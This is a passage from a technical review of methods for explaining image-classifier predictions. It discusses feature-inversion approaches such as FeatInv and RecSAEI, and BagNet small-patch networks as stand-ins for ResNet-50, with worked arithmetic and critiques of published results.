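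By this point the method is a search for a region that is both sufficient and necessary, with blur as the replacement, and inversion only provides the starting point. Du and colleagues tested it mainly by how well the masks located labelled objects. Boxes drawn around the masks had an error of 38.2% on ImageNet, compared with 48.1% for CAM. On a test of whether the brightest point fell on an object of the right class, the method scored 54.7%, Grad-CAM scored 55.0%, and always choosing the middle of the image scored 48.3%. As with Grad-CAM maps, a good fit to the object doesn't show that a mask matches what the network used. The results also depended heavily on which channels the mask was made from. Using the convolutional layer just before the chosen one raised the box error from 38.2% to 49.2%.

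### FeatInv

More recent methods fill in undetermined details with a generator instead of blurring them. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a small, pretrained version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to create an image. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adds a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of the model's layers that steers it towards the features. For ResNet-50, it enlarges the 7-by-7 grid to 32 by 32 by interpolation and passes the result through a small convolutional network before the ControlNet. It uses the same text prompt for every image, which specifies only a detailed, high-quality picture.

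Neukirch and colleagues trained separate ControlNets for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, a newer version of the transformer Swin. This took about two days per classifier on two graphics cards, using the ImageNet training set. They also trained versions that received only the pooled features, copied to every location. Then they reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs, ten per class, and fed the results back into the classifier:

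| Network | Features | Median cosine similarity | Original top class ranked first | Original top class in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

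Cosine similarity compares the directions of two cells' channel vectors and is 1 when the directions are identical. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Neukirch and colleagues found that the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions looked very much like the originals, including their colours and fine details. The ResNet-50 reconstructions usually had the right kind of object in the right place but were much less accurate in colour and texture.

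A similarity of 0.40 is low for a method meant to reproduce the grid. If the two vectors have the same length, the squared error relative to the original is $2(1 - 0.40) = 1.2$, which is worse than the error of 1 from replacing the cell's values with zeros. The best possible rescaling would only reduce the error to $1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$. One reason for the low similarity may be that FeatInv never compares features during training. It learns to remove noise from photographs using the grid as a hint, and a good match is a by-product. Anyone who needs a closer match could generate many candidates and keep the one whose grid is nearest to the original.

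Even a close overall match can lose the evidence for a prediction, because the channels that decide it may make up only a small part of the grid. Suppose a cell has three channels, for water, scales and fingers, with values of 8, 6 and 1. The lead of "tench" over its rival depends only on the fingers channel, which has a weight of 10, so the lead is 10 points. A reconstruction with values of 8, 6 and 0 has a cosine similarity of 0.995 and a relative squared error of 1%, but its lead is zero. One should therefore also compute the difference map between the two classes for the reconstruction and compare it cell by cell with the map for the photograph.

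### How much the prior supplies

ResNet-50 gave FeatInv's reconstruction the same top class as the original image in 63% of cases. Neukirch and colleagues also generated images without any features, using only the name of each class and its broader category. ResNet-50 assigned 68% of these to the intended class, and 89% had it in the top five. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reconstructions had to match ResNet-50's prediction for a particular photograph, even when that prediction was wrong. Still, the class name and category alone produced a match at least as often, so agreement on the top class shows little about whether the reconstruction preserves what the network responded to, beyond the fact that the grid identifies the class.

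The cross-model results support the same conclusion. Neukirch and colleagues gave each classifier the reconstructions made from the other two classifiers' features. ResNet-50 matched the original prediction for 63% of the reconstructions from its own features, 72% of those from ConvNeXt's and 77% of those from SwinV2's. For the reconstructions from ResNet-50's features, ConvNeXt matched it 60% of the time and SwinV2 65%. If those reconstructions had preserved something only ResNet-50 relied on, we would expect ResNet-50 to do clearly better on them than the other two, but it did not.

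Neukirch and colleagues take the transfer between models as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the generator adds typical class details that any classifier recognises, or that newer networks retain more of the photograph, so their reconstructions are closer to it. The experiment can't separate these three explanations, but under all of them a high match rate is poor evidence about behaviour specific to ResNet-50, such as reliance on a shortcut.

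A generator trained on many photographs of anglers may, like VITAL, draw fingers with a tench whether or not the network responds to them. Generating several pictures from the same grid won't reveal this, since the generator would add fingers to all of them. A better test is to reconstruct photographs of tench with and without fingers. If fingers appear in 18 of 20 reconstructions of photographs with fingers and 3 of 20 without, the grid contains information about them. If they appear in 18 and 17, the generator is probably adding them, or the grid contains the same signal whether or not fingers are present, and in either case the reconstruction can't show whether the photograph contained fingers.

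*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates which parts of an image the features don't determine. One network predicts the average image for the given features, in the compressed form used by an image generator, and another predicts how far real images spread around that average. These predictions define a distribution and include an *uncertainty map*, which is high where images with the same features differ. A generator then turns a random sample from the distribution into a realistic image. The method is meant to produce pictures that people and other vision models can use, not to explain classifiers, but the map could show a reader which details came from the generator rather than the features. The map also includes the first network's errors, so a high value may mean only that the predicted average was wrong.

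### Recoverable and used

A poor reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that the features lack information, though *inversion* is often used to measure how much a network's features retain about an image. With FeatInv, only 22% of the reconstructions made from ResNet-50's pooled features received the original top class, even though the network computes its logits from nothing but these 2,048 channel means. The class information was present, but the decoder didn't turn it into a picture that ResNet-50 would classify the same way. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that reconstruction quality directly measures how much information the features preserve, which *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) holds, using a vision transformer as its worked example.

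Even if a detail in a good reconstruction certainly came from the features, the prediction may not depend on it. In ResNet-50, each cell affects the difference between two class scores only through one weighted sum of its 2,048 channel values. The values can change in 2,047 independent directions without affecting that difference, and any of those changes could alter the reconstruction.

Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed a photograph of an apple from all 1,000 class scores in AlexNet's final layer, then from only the five highest, and then from the other 995. The quality of the reconstruction depended mainly on the 995 low scores, so these contained most of the information needed to recover the picture.

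Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid whole-image reconstruction because it mixes the effects of every layer with the decoder's own prior. They take one convolutional layer at a time and ask how well a linear decoder can recover the small patch of input that the layer's filters cover. Their measure is the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder recovers on new images:

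$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the input patches}}$$

In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tested, including ResNet-50, recoverability in layers with filters wider than one location fell from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. ResNet-50's blocks also contain 1-by-1 convolutions that increase the number of channels, and these lost almost nothing at any depth. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of independent directions in which the input varied, relative to the number of output channels. Four layers of the same shape in ResNet-50 had recoverability values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the input to the 0.85 layer varied in the fewest directions.

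Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced each layer's weights with random ones, leaving its input unchanged. Averaged over ResNet-50's layers, recoverability was practically the same, 0.003 higher with random weights than with trained ones. In AlexNet, it was 0.103 higher with random weights. Random weights are not trained to keep the details that help with classification, so a layer passing on a detail doesn't show that training selected it. These values are lower limits, because a more powerful decoder can often recover more. $R^2$ also depends mostly on properties that vary a lot, so it could be high even if a small detail that decides the class is lost.

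In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured how much they could disturb a network's features and still recover the image. They added noise to the VGG-19 features of 64 photographs, then searched for images that matched the noisy features, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did. Their prior was an untrained network whose structure favours smooth images. They avoided pretrained generators because these could add biases from their own training data.

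Onoo and colleagues measured distance as one minus the correlation, and counted an image as recovered if its distance from the original pixels was below 0.1. The greatest disturbance that still allowed recovery averaged 0.81 in the first layer, 0.73 in the fifth, 0.40 in the ninth and 0.11 in the thirteenth of 16 convolutional layers. When they added noise to the image itself, with no classifier involved, this limit was 0.32, so the prior alone can't explain the higher limits in the early layers.

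In the early layers, very different feature values lead to almost the same picture. A reconstruction can therefore look perfect even when its features are far from the original ones, and the later layers may assign the two sets of features to different classes. Near the feature grid, the tolerance is small partly because Onoo and colleagues define it as zero when the image can't be recovered to within 0.1 even from undisturbed features. This becomes more likely with depth.

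They also compared eight photographs that VGG-19 classified correctly with eight that it got wrong. The misclassified ones tolerated less disturbance, especially in later layers. With so few images this is only suggestive, but misclassified photographs, which are often the ones people want to check, may also be the hardest to invert reliably.

### Editing a feature and reconstructing the result

Comparing two reconstructions from the same decoder can reveal more than either one alone, because they share most of the decoder's prior. Neukirch and colleagues reduce one concept in the feature grid to a quarter of its strength and run FeatInv on the original and edited grids with the same random noise. They repeat this five times and take the median difference at each pixel. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the maps for three ConvNeXt concepts covered the sky, the head and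 breast, and the branches and leaves.

The generator supplies the fine outlines that make these maps much more detailed than a 7-by-7 heatmap. FeatInv also enlarges the grid by interpolation, just as ordinary heatmaps do, so the maps are weak evidence about which pixels influenced a cell. Strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it, perhaps because strengthening produced grids unlike any in FeatInv's training data. Neukirch and colleagues recommend developing a way to detect such grids.

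Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether edited reconstructions help to explain a feature. Their method, RecSAEI, works on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, both vision transformers, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the image. RecSAEI applies a sparse autoencoder to these vectors and changes the strength $z_k$ of one of its directions, $w_k$, by a factor $\gamma$:

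$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Adding the change to the original vector $h$ keeps the part of $h$ that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. RecSAEI edits only the patches where the feature is strongest, and a pretrained decoder then turns the edited vectors into an image. In one example, the photographs that most activated a feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might have represented the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

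For each of 1,000 features, Gu and colleagues chose five pairs of new photographs that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra various kinds of evidence about the feature and asked it which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet:

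| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| High-activation images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High-activation images and edited reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Edited reconstructions raised scores by 1.9 points on NABirds but lowered them by 3.3 points on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs with low activation raised them by 6.7 and 2.2 points, respectively. Across two models and four collections of images, adding edited reconstructions to high-activation images helped in seven of eight cases, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while adding low-activation photographs helped in all eight, by 1.7 to 6.9. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier. That could explain a smaller benefit, but not why the reconstructions made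 the answers worse. Low-activation photographs take almost no work to find and need no decoder, so it makes sense to use them first.

When RecSAEI changed a single patch feature, the feature's measured response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so an edited picture may show the effect of something other than the intended change. An adaptation to ResNet-50 should feed each edited picture back into the network and discard it if the chosen feature didn't change as intended.

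Measuring how much the feature matters to the prediction does not require a picture. Multiplying the strength of a direction in ResNet-50's grid by $\gamma$ changes a cell's lead by exactly $\gamma - 1$ times that direction's contribution to the lead. Suppose halving a direction's strength reduces a cell's lead from 10 points to 4 and makes the fingers fade from the reconstruction. The six-point drop is a measured change in the network's output, but "fingers" is still only a proposed name for the direction and has to pass the same tests on real photographs as any other description.

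## Approximating the whole network with one that sees only small patches

Evidence maps, feature descriptions and inversions all leave ResNet-50 unchanged, so a cell in its grid can still depend on nearly every pixel of the photograph. A *small-patch network* avoids this problem by scoring each small patch of the image separately and averaging the scores, so anyone can calculate how much each patch contributed. But it is a different network, so its evidence map is informative about ResNet-50 only if the two work in a similar way.

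### How BagNet scores an image

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) altered ResNet-50 to build a small-patch network called BagNet. The name comes from bag-of-features models, which were among the most successful image classifiers before deep learning. These models count how often each of a fixed set of small visual patterns occurs in an image and ignore where they occur, much like sorting documents by counting their words. The best of these models reached a top-5 accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet.

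BagNet keeps the general structure of ResNet-50 but replaces most of the 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 convolutions, which don't widen the receptive field. One 3-by-3 convolution near the input gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Each of the four stages then keeps at most one more, and by the usual receptive-field arithmetic these widen the field to 5, 9, 17 and finally 33 pixels. BagNet-33 keeps all four of these later convolutions, BagNet-17 the first three and BagNet-9 the first two. BagNet also shrinks the image less than ResNet-50 does. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart instead of 32, which gives BagNet-33 a grid of 24 by 24 cells for a 224-pixel image.

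From there on, BagNet works like ResNet-50, and the logit is the average of the local class scores over all $N$ cells:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} s_c(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the patch of pixels beneath cell $p$. Unlike a local score in ResNet-50, $s_c(x_p)$ depends only on the patch, so the same patch gets the same score wherever it appears. The evidence map therefore locates evidence exactly to within a patch, without requiring an estimate of the effective receptive field.

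The map isn't exact down to the pixel, because the patches overlap, and a pixel near the middle of the image lies in about 17 of BagNet-33's patches. The map also doesn't directly show what covering a patch would do, since the cover gets its own score. If a patch gives "tench" a lead of 6 points over its rival and a grey square in the same place would give a lead of 1, covering the patch removes only 5 of the 6 points.

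BagNet is surprisingly accurate given how small its patches are. With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image, its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5%, similar to AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches it was 87.6%, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50. BagNet is slower because its grid is finer. It processes about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50 on the same hardware.

Brendel and Bethge also replaced every local score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With some thresholds, top-5 accuracy was within three or four percentage points of the original model's. For most images, counting the patches that score above the threshold for a class works nearly as well as summing every patch's score. A typical BagNet prediction probably depends on many patches, so covering only the highest-scoring one may change little.

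### The tench and the fingers

To find out what BagNet had learned about a class, Brendel and Bethge ran it on all the ImageNet validation images and collected the patches that scored highest for that class. They kept patches from images labelled with that class separate from the rest, because the rest show what could cause a mistake. For "book jacket", the best patches showed text, including text on T-shirts and websites. Flamingos' beaks scored highly for "flamingo", but so did the beaks of other birds, such as storks.

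For "tench", the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch, so a hand is a good predictor of the label. BagNet makes this shortcut unusually easy to find because each patch covers exactly the receptive field and so contains everything its score depends on, which avoids the cropping problem that galleries for ResNet-50 have. But the patches contain both skin and green background, so measuring how much each contributes would still require editing the patches.

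Other networks have learned something similar. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that changes an image just enough for a classifier to assign it to a chosen class. When the target was "tench", human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the results. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that human faces were highly relevant to "tench" in ResNet-101. Both cues come from the same habit among anglers, but a check that covered only fingers could miss a network's reliance on faces. BagNet is good at suggesting which shortcuts the training photographs make available, but which of them another network uses has to be checked separately.

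### Similar scores and similar mistakes

Brendel and Bethge also argued that ordinary networks may work much like BagNet. One piece of evidence is that BagNet's logits correlate with those of VGG-16, at 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33.

These figures are high, but a correlation over many classes depends mostly on the easy distinctions. Suppose VGG-16 gives "tench", "goldfish", "chair" and "lamp" logits of 9, 8, 0 and −1, while BagNet gives them 8, 9, 0 and −1. The correlation is 0.99, yet the two networks predict different fish. The correlation should also rise with BagNet's accuracy, however BagNet classifies images, because two good classifiers both give high scores to the right class. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint. To check a particular prediction, it would be better to subtract the rival class's logit from the predicted class's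 logit in each network, then correlate the two differences across a few hundred relevant photographs.

They also compared accuracy class by class, and found that BagNet-33 and the standard networks tended to do well on the same classes and badly on the same classes. This is only limited evidence that the networks work alike, because even very different networks make many of the same mistakes. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models, including BagNet-33, a vision transformer and a recurrent network. Nearly all of them classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. People shown pairs of images could tell which one was easy for networks 81% of the time, so the images themselves must account for much of the agreement.

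Meding and colleagues measured agreement with *error consistency*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their mistakes were independent. For networks with accuracies of 66% and 76%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is already 58%. When Meding and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest images, $\kappa$ dropped sharply and came close to zero for many pairs of models. Shared mistakes on the full validation set are therefore weak evidence that BagNet and ResNet-50 use the same strategy. The images of middling difficulty are the ones to compare.

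### Scrambled images

Moving patches around without altering them makes no difference to BagNet's logits. If an ordinary network also ignores the arrangement of image parts, scrambling an image should do it little harm. Cutting up the image and shuffling the pieces is a crude way to test this, because every cut destroys the patches that it crosses. Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis method instead. For a layer with channel values $F_{ik}$, where $i$ is the channel and $k$ the location, it computes the *Gram matrix*

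$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

which records how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active together but sums out where. The method then searches for an image with the same Gram matrices as the photograph. The results contain familiar fragments in the wrong places, and people find many of them hard to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

This shows that VGG-16 can recognize an object without its global arrangement. It less clearly shows that VGG-16 relies on patches as small as BagNet's. The Gram matrices come from the hidden layers of a VGG network, so the search produces images that preserve the statistics VGG responds to, and a high score is partly a result of the method. The deeper layers also have receptive fields far wider than 33 pixels, so a scrambled image can keep quite large structures intact.

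The method doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet. Brendel and Bethge suggest the reason might be stronger interactions between distant image parts, which would make these networks less like BagNet. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*. They studied a related technique that uses Gram matrices to copy the style of one image onto another. It gave much better results when they removed the shortcuts from ResNet-50, and much worse ones when they added shortcuts to a network resembling VGG. The shortcuts let a few activations grow very large from layer to layer, so the search mainly reproduces those. Much of this happened even in networks with random weights, which have not learned to rely on anything. The method's failure on ResNet-50 is therefore no evidence either way about whether that network resembles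 BagNet.

### Do separate changes add up?

A small-patch network has another property that one can test in any classifier. Let $\ell(x)$ be a logit and let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ be changes to separate parts of the image. If the changes are more than $q$ pixels apart in a BagNet with $q$-pixel patches, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Bigl(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \bigl[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\bigr]$$

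The left side is the effect of making all the changes at once, and the right side is the sum of their separate effects. They are equal because no patch is wide enough to contain two of the changes. Brendel and Bethge write that five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

To measure how far other networks depart from this, they divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This masks about a quarter of the image and leaves a gap one square wide between the masks. They computed both sides of the equation for each image and measured the correlation between them. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted very little. Interactions were stronger in the deeper, more accurate networks.

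The difference makes sense given the effective receptive fields. The window that a cell mainly depends on is about twice as wide in ResNet-50 as in VGG-16, so more pairs of parts can interact within it.

A high correlation doesn't show that the two sides of the equation are equal. If masking everything at once always did twice as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be 1 even though the equation failed every time. Anyone repeating the test should therefore also report the average ratio of the two sides. Even a network that passes the test may not use BagNet's features.

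### Masking the patches that BagNet ranks highest

The most practical comparison asks whether BagNet can find the parts of an image that matter to another network. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's evidence maps to choose 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, masked them, and measured the other network's average confidence in its original top class. They did the same with four heatmap methods that have full access to the network under test. The best of these was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. A lower number means that the masked squares mattered more:

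| Network tested | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet-17 did better than DeepLIFT on every network, without access to the networks' weights. This is the best argument for using it to find the important parts of an image.

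The networks may still respond to different features in the same patches. Suppose a photo shows a hand gripping a tench just behind the head. BagNet might score the patches there highly because of the fingers, while ResNet-50 might depend on the gill cover between them. Masking those patches would hurt both networks' predictions, so the test would show perfect agreement. Agreement on location narrows down where to look for the feature but doesn't identify it.

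The three BagNets also rank differently in the two comparisons. BagNet-33's logits are the closest to VGG-16's, but its map was the least effective of the three for choosing which squares to mask in VGG-16. This may be because smaller patches give sharper maps, which suit 8-pixel masks. If so, the masking score partly measures how sharp the map is, and neither comparison alone is enough to identify the best stand-in.

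Brendel and Bethge also take the table as a sign that deeper networks resemble BagNet less, because masking reduced the deeper networks' confidence less than VGG-16's. This may be right, but the averages don't include each network's confidence before masking, and a network that started out more confident would still be more confident after the same loss. BagNet-17's advantage over DeepLIFT was also much larger in the three deeper networks (0.10 to 0.12) than in VGG-16 (0.01), although DeepLIFT may work badly on them. The interactions between distant parts are better evidence that the match weakens with depth. Such interactions are also expected in networks whose cells combine information over a wider area.

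### Texture, local shape and small patches

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, cited BagNet as a sign that local information such as texture might be enough for ImageNet. They tested people and networks on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%.

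Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these images don't isolate texture. The elephant skin also includes colour and small pieces of outline, and it fills the background as well as the cat, so the network receives far more of it than of the cat's shape. A network that labels such an image "elephant" may still not depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

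They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, with 3 by 3 tiles for global shape and 6 by 6 for local shape. The test set consisted of 800 photographs in 16 broad categories:

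| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that this reliance comes from its training rather than from convolution itself.

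The contrast between 80% and 28% is less clear-cut than it looks, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge structure. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Smoothing reduced accuracy less than shuffling did for 88% of the classes, but a network that loses 38% of its accuracy when a filter removes about half the texture still depends partly on texture.

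Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the tile boundaries from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the boundaries alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. Most of the drop therefore comes from moving the tiles, though the false edges contribute.

#### Does the shuffle refute the small-patch account?

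Some arithmetic that is not in Burgert and colleagues' paper suggests that ResNet-50's fall to 28% on their shuffled images can't settle whether it resembles BagNet, even though a network relying on small patches might be expected to survive shuffling. Burgert and colleagues did not test BagNet on those images.

In a 6-by-6 shuffle of a 224-pixel image, each tile is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 positions along each axis. Six tiles allow 30 such positions, out of 192 in the whole image, or 16%. The window has to fit in both directions, so only about 2% of windows escape a cut. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

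| Patch size | Uncut after 3-by-3 shuffle | Uncut after 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2% |
| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |

The 6-by-6 shuffle would thus damage almost every patch used by a network that worked exactly like BagNet-33, so we would expect such a network to lose much of its accuracy. The 3-by-3 shuffle destroys the object's overall shape but leaves 43% of the patches whole, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy under it, which fits the small-patch account rather well.

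The 6-by-6 shuffle leaves nearly two thirds of the 9-pixel windows intact, yet ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy, so BagNet-9 looks like a poor stand-in unless the false edges caused most of the loss. Whether BagNet-33 is a better one remains open, because a cut window can still contain a whole eye, and the count of intact windows doesn't measure how much a cut matters. Running BagNet-33 on the same shuffled photographs would show whether it loses about as much accuracy as ResNet-50.

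The disagreement over texture is partly about terminology. A 33-pixel patch can hold local shapes such as a beak, an eye or the edge of a fin, so it can be true both that ResNet-50 relies on local shape and that it relies on small patches. Burgert and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that it relies on fine surface texture alone.

ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe, however, kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, which left hardly any 33-pixel window intact. This may be partly because the recipe includes images with rectangles pasted in from other photographs, so the network was trained on cut edges. But on an 8-by-8 grid, boundary lines alone hurt it about as much as the standard version (55% and 54%), while the full shuffle left it with 34% against 7%. It evidently gets more from small, displaced pieces than the standard version does. The shuffle only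 tests whether scrambled pieces are enough, so the network may still use their arrangement when the photograph is whole. Brendel and Bethge made their comparisons in 2019, before recipes of this kind, so their findings may not hold for current weights.

#### Same pieces, different object

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoided cutting images arbitrarily. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model scores a point only if it recognises both objects. Both images contain the same pieces, so the model has to use their arrangement. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time.

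BagNet-33 scored 5.5% and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best models, which were vision transformers, scored almost 78%. Doshi and colleagues also compared the internal features of different images. In ResNet-50, up to the last layer, the features of two pictures made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two pictures of the same kind of animal.

ResNet-50 is thus much closer to BagNet than to the best models, at least for pieces 64 pixels wide. It still scored three times as high as BagNet-33, but the scores are all multiples of 1/72, so the difference is probably 12 pairs against 4. The pictures are dark, painted figures on grey backgrounds, and both networks may have failed on some because of this style. The results suggest that ResNet-50 makes limited use of arrangements that BagNet cannot detect.

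### Checking another network's prediction with BagNet

These comparisons are too weak for BagNet's map to replace a test on the original network. BagNet is more useful as a quick source of hypotheses, since it produces its map in one pass per image, whereas sliding a cover over the image needs a separate pass for every position. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) uses it this way to find weaknesses in a ResNet without looking inside it. A patch is suspicious if it counts strongly towards "car" in BagNet but does not show a car. The researchers then build a test set around that patch and try it on the ResNet.

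The same approach works for a single disputed photograph. The first step is to run BagNet on the whole image. According to Brendel's *bag of local features models*, the documentation for the released networks, the image doesn't need to be cut into patches, and BagNet takes the same input format as torchvision's classifiers. The original BagNet-33 loses accuracy at lower numerical precision. According to berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated release, its top-1 accuracy is 66.7% at full 32-bit precision but only 58.0% in mixed precision, because some of its layers contribute only rounding noise. The faster TF32 format, which some versions of PyTorch use by default, reduces it to 64.2%. The retrained version stays at about 65.5% in all three.

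The next step is to check whether BagNet predicts the same class as the original network. If the original predicts "tench" and BagNet predicts "barracouta", BagNet's map explains a different prediction. If they agree, one can compare how far each network scores that class above the same rival class in a few hundred similar photographs, including some that the original gets wrong. Photographs that every classifier gets right are best left out, because they make any two networks look alike.

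The next step is to subtract BagNet's map for the rival class from its map for the predicted class and look at the patches where the difference is largest, both in the disputed photograph and in others. If those patches for "tench" show fingers in dozens of photographs, "fingers" is a reasonable hypothesis. If they show fingers only in the disputed photograph, the match could be an accident.

The decisive step is to cover those patches in the photograph and run the *original* network. For comparison, the same test needs control patches of the same size and layout, some chosen at random and others from parts of the object that BagNet scored near the middle. Suppose covering BagNet's patches cuts the lead of "tench" by 5 points. If covering the controls cuts it by only 1 point, BagNet's patches contain something that matters to the original network's prediction. But if covering the controls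 on the fish cuts it by 4.5, BagNet has done little more than locate the fish. The covers can themselves affect the prediction, so it's worth trying more than one kind.

It also helps to cover two parts separately and then together, as in the additivity test. Suppose covering the fingers lowers the lead by 2 points and covering the fish's head lowers it by 3:

| Fall with both covered | Likely meaning |
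|---|---|
| About 5 points | The evidence adds up, as it would in BagNet |
| 9 points | Either part can largely make up for the loss of the other |
| 3 points | Much of the evidence depends on having both |

In the second and third cases, a map that gives each part a fixed share of the evidence is misleading for the original network, even if it is exact for BagNet.

BagNet is a poor stand-in if it predicts a different class, if its leads don't track the original's on similar images, or if covering its best patches has no more effect than covering the controls. It is also a poor one if the original was trained to use larger structures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which keeps the outlines but makes local texture a poor guide to the class. After training on these, ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.0% on new repainted images,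 compared with 48.9% for BagNet-33 and 10.0% for BagNet-9. ResNet-50's share of shape answers in the cat-and-elephant test rose from 22% to 81%. Its architecture had not changed, so knowing that a network is a ResNet-50 is not enough to tell whether BagNet resembles it.

Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture and less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs, so a small-patch network may approximate the aerial models better. But the released BagNets can predict only ImageNet's classes. Any other task requires training a small-patch network on the new images, and it may then make more sense to use that network instead of the original, as researchers have done with medical images.

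## Training a small-patch network to replace the original: retinal images

When a small-patch network makes the prediction itself, its evidence map shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the decision, so the network doesn't need to closely resemble another one. The important questions are then how much less accurate it is than the network it replaces, and whether the patches make sense to experts in the subject.

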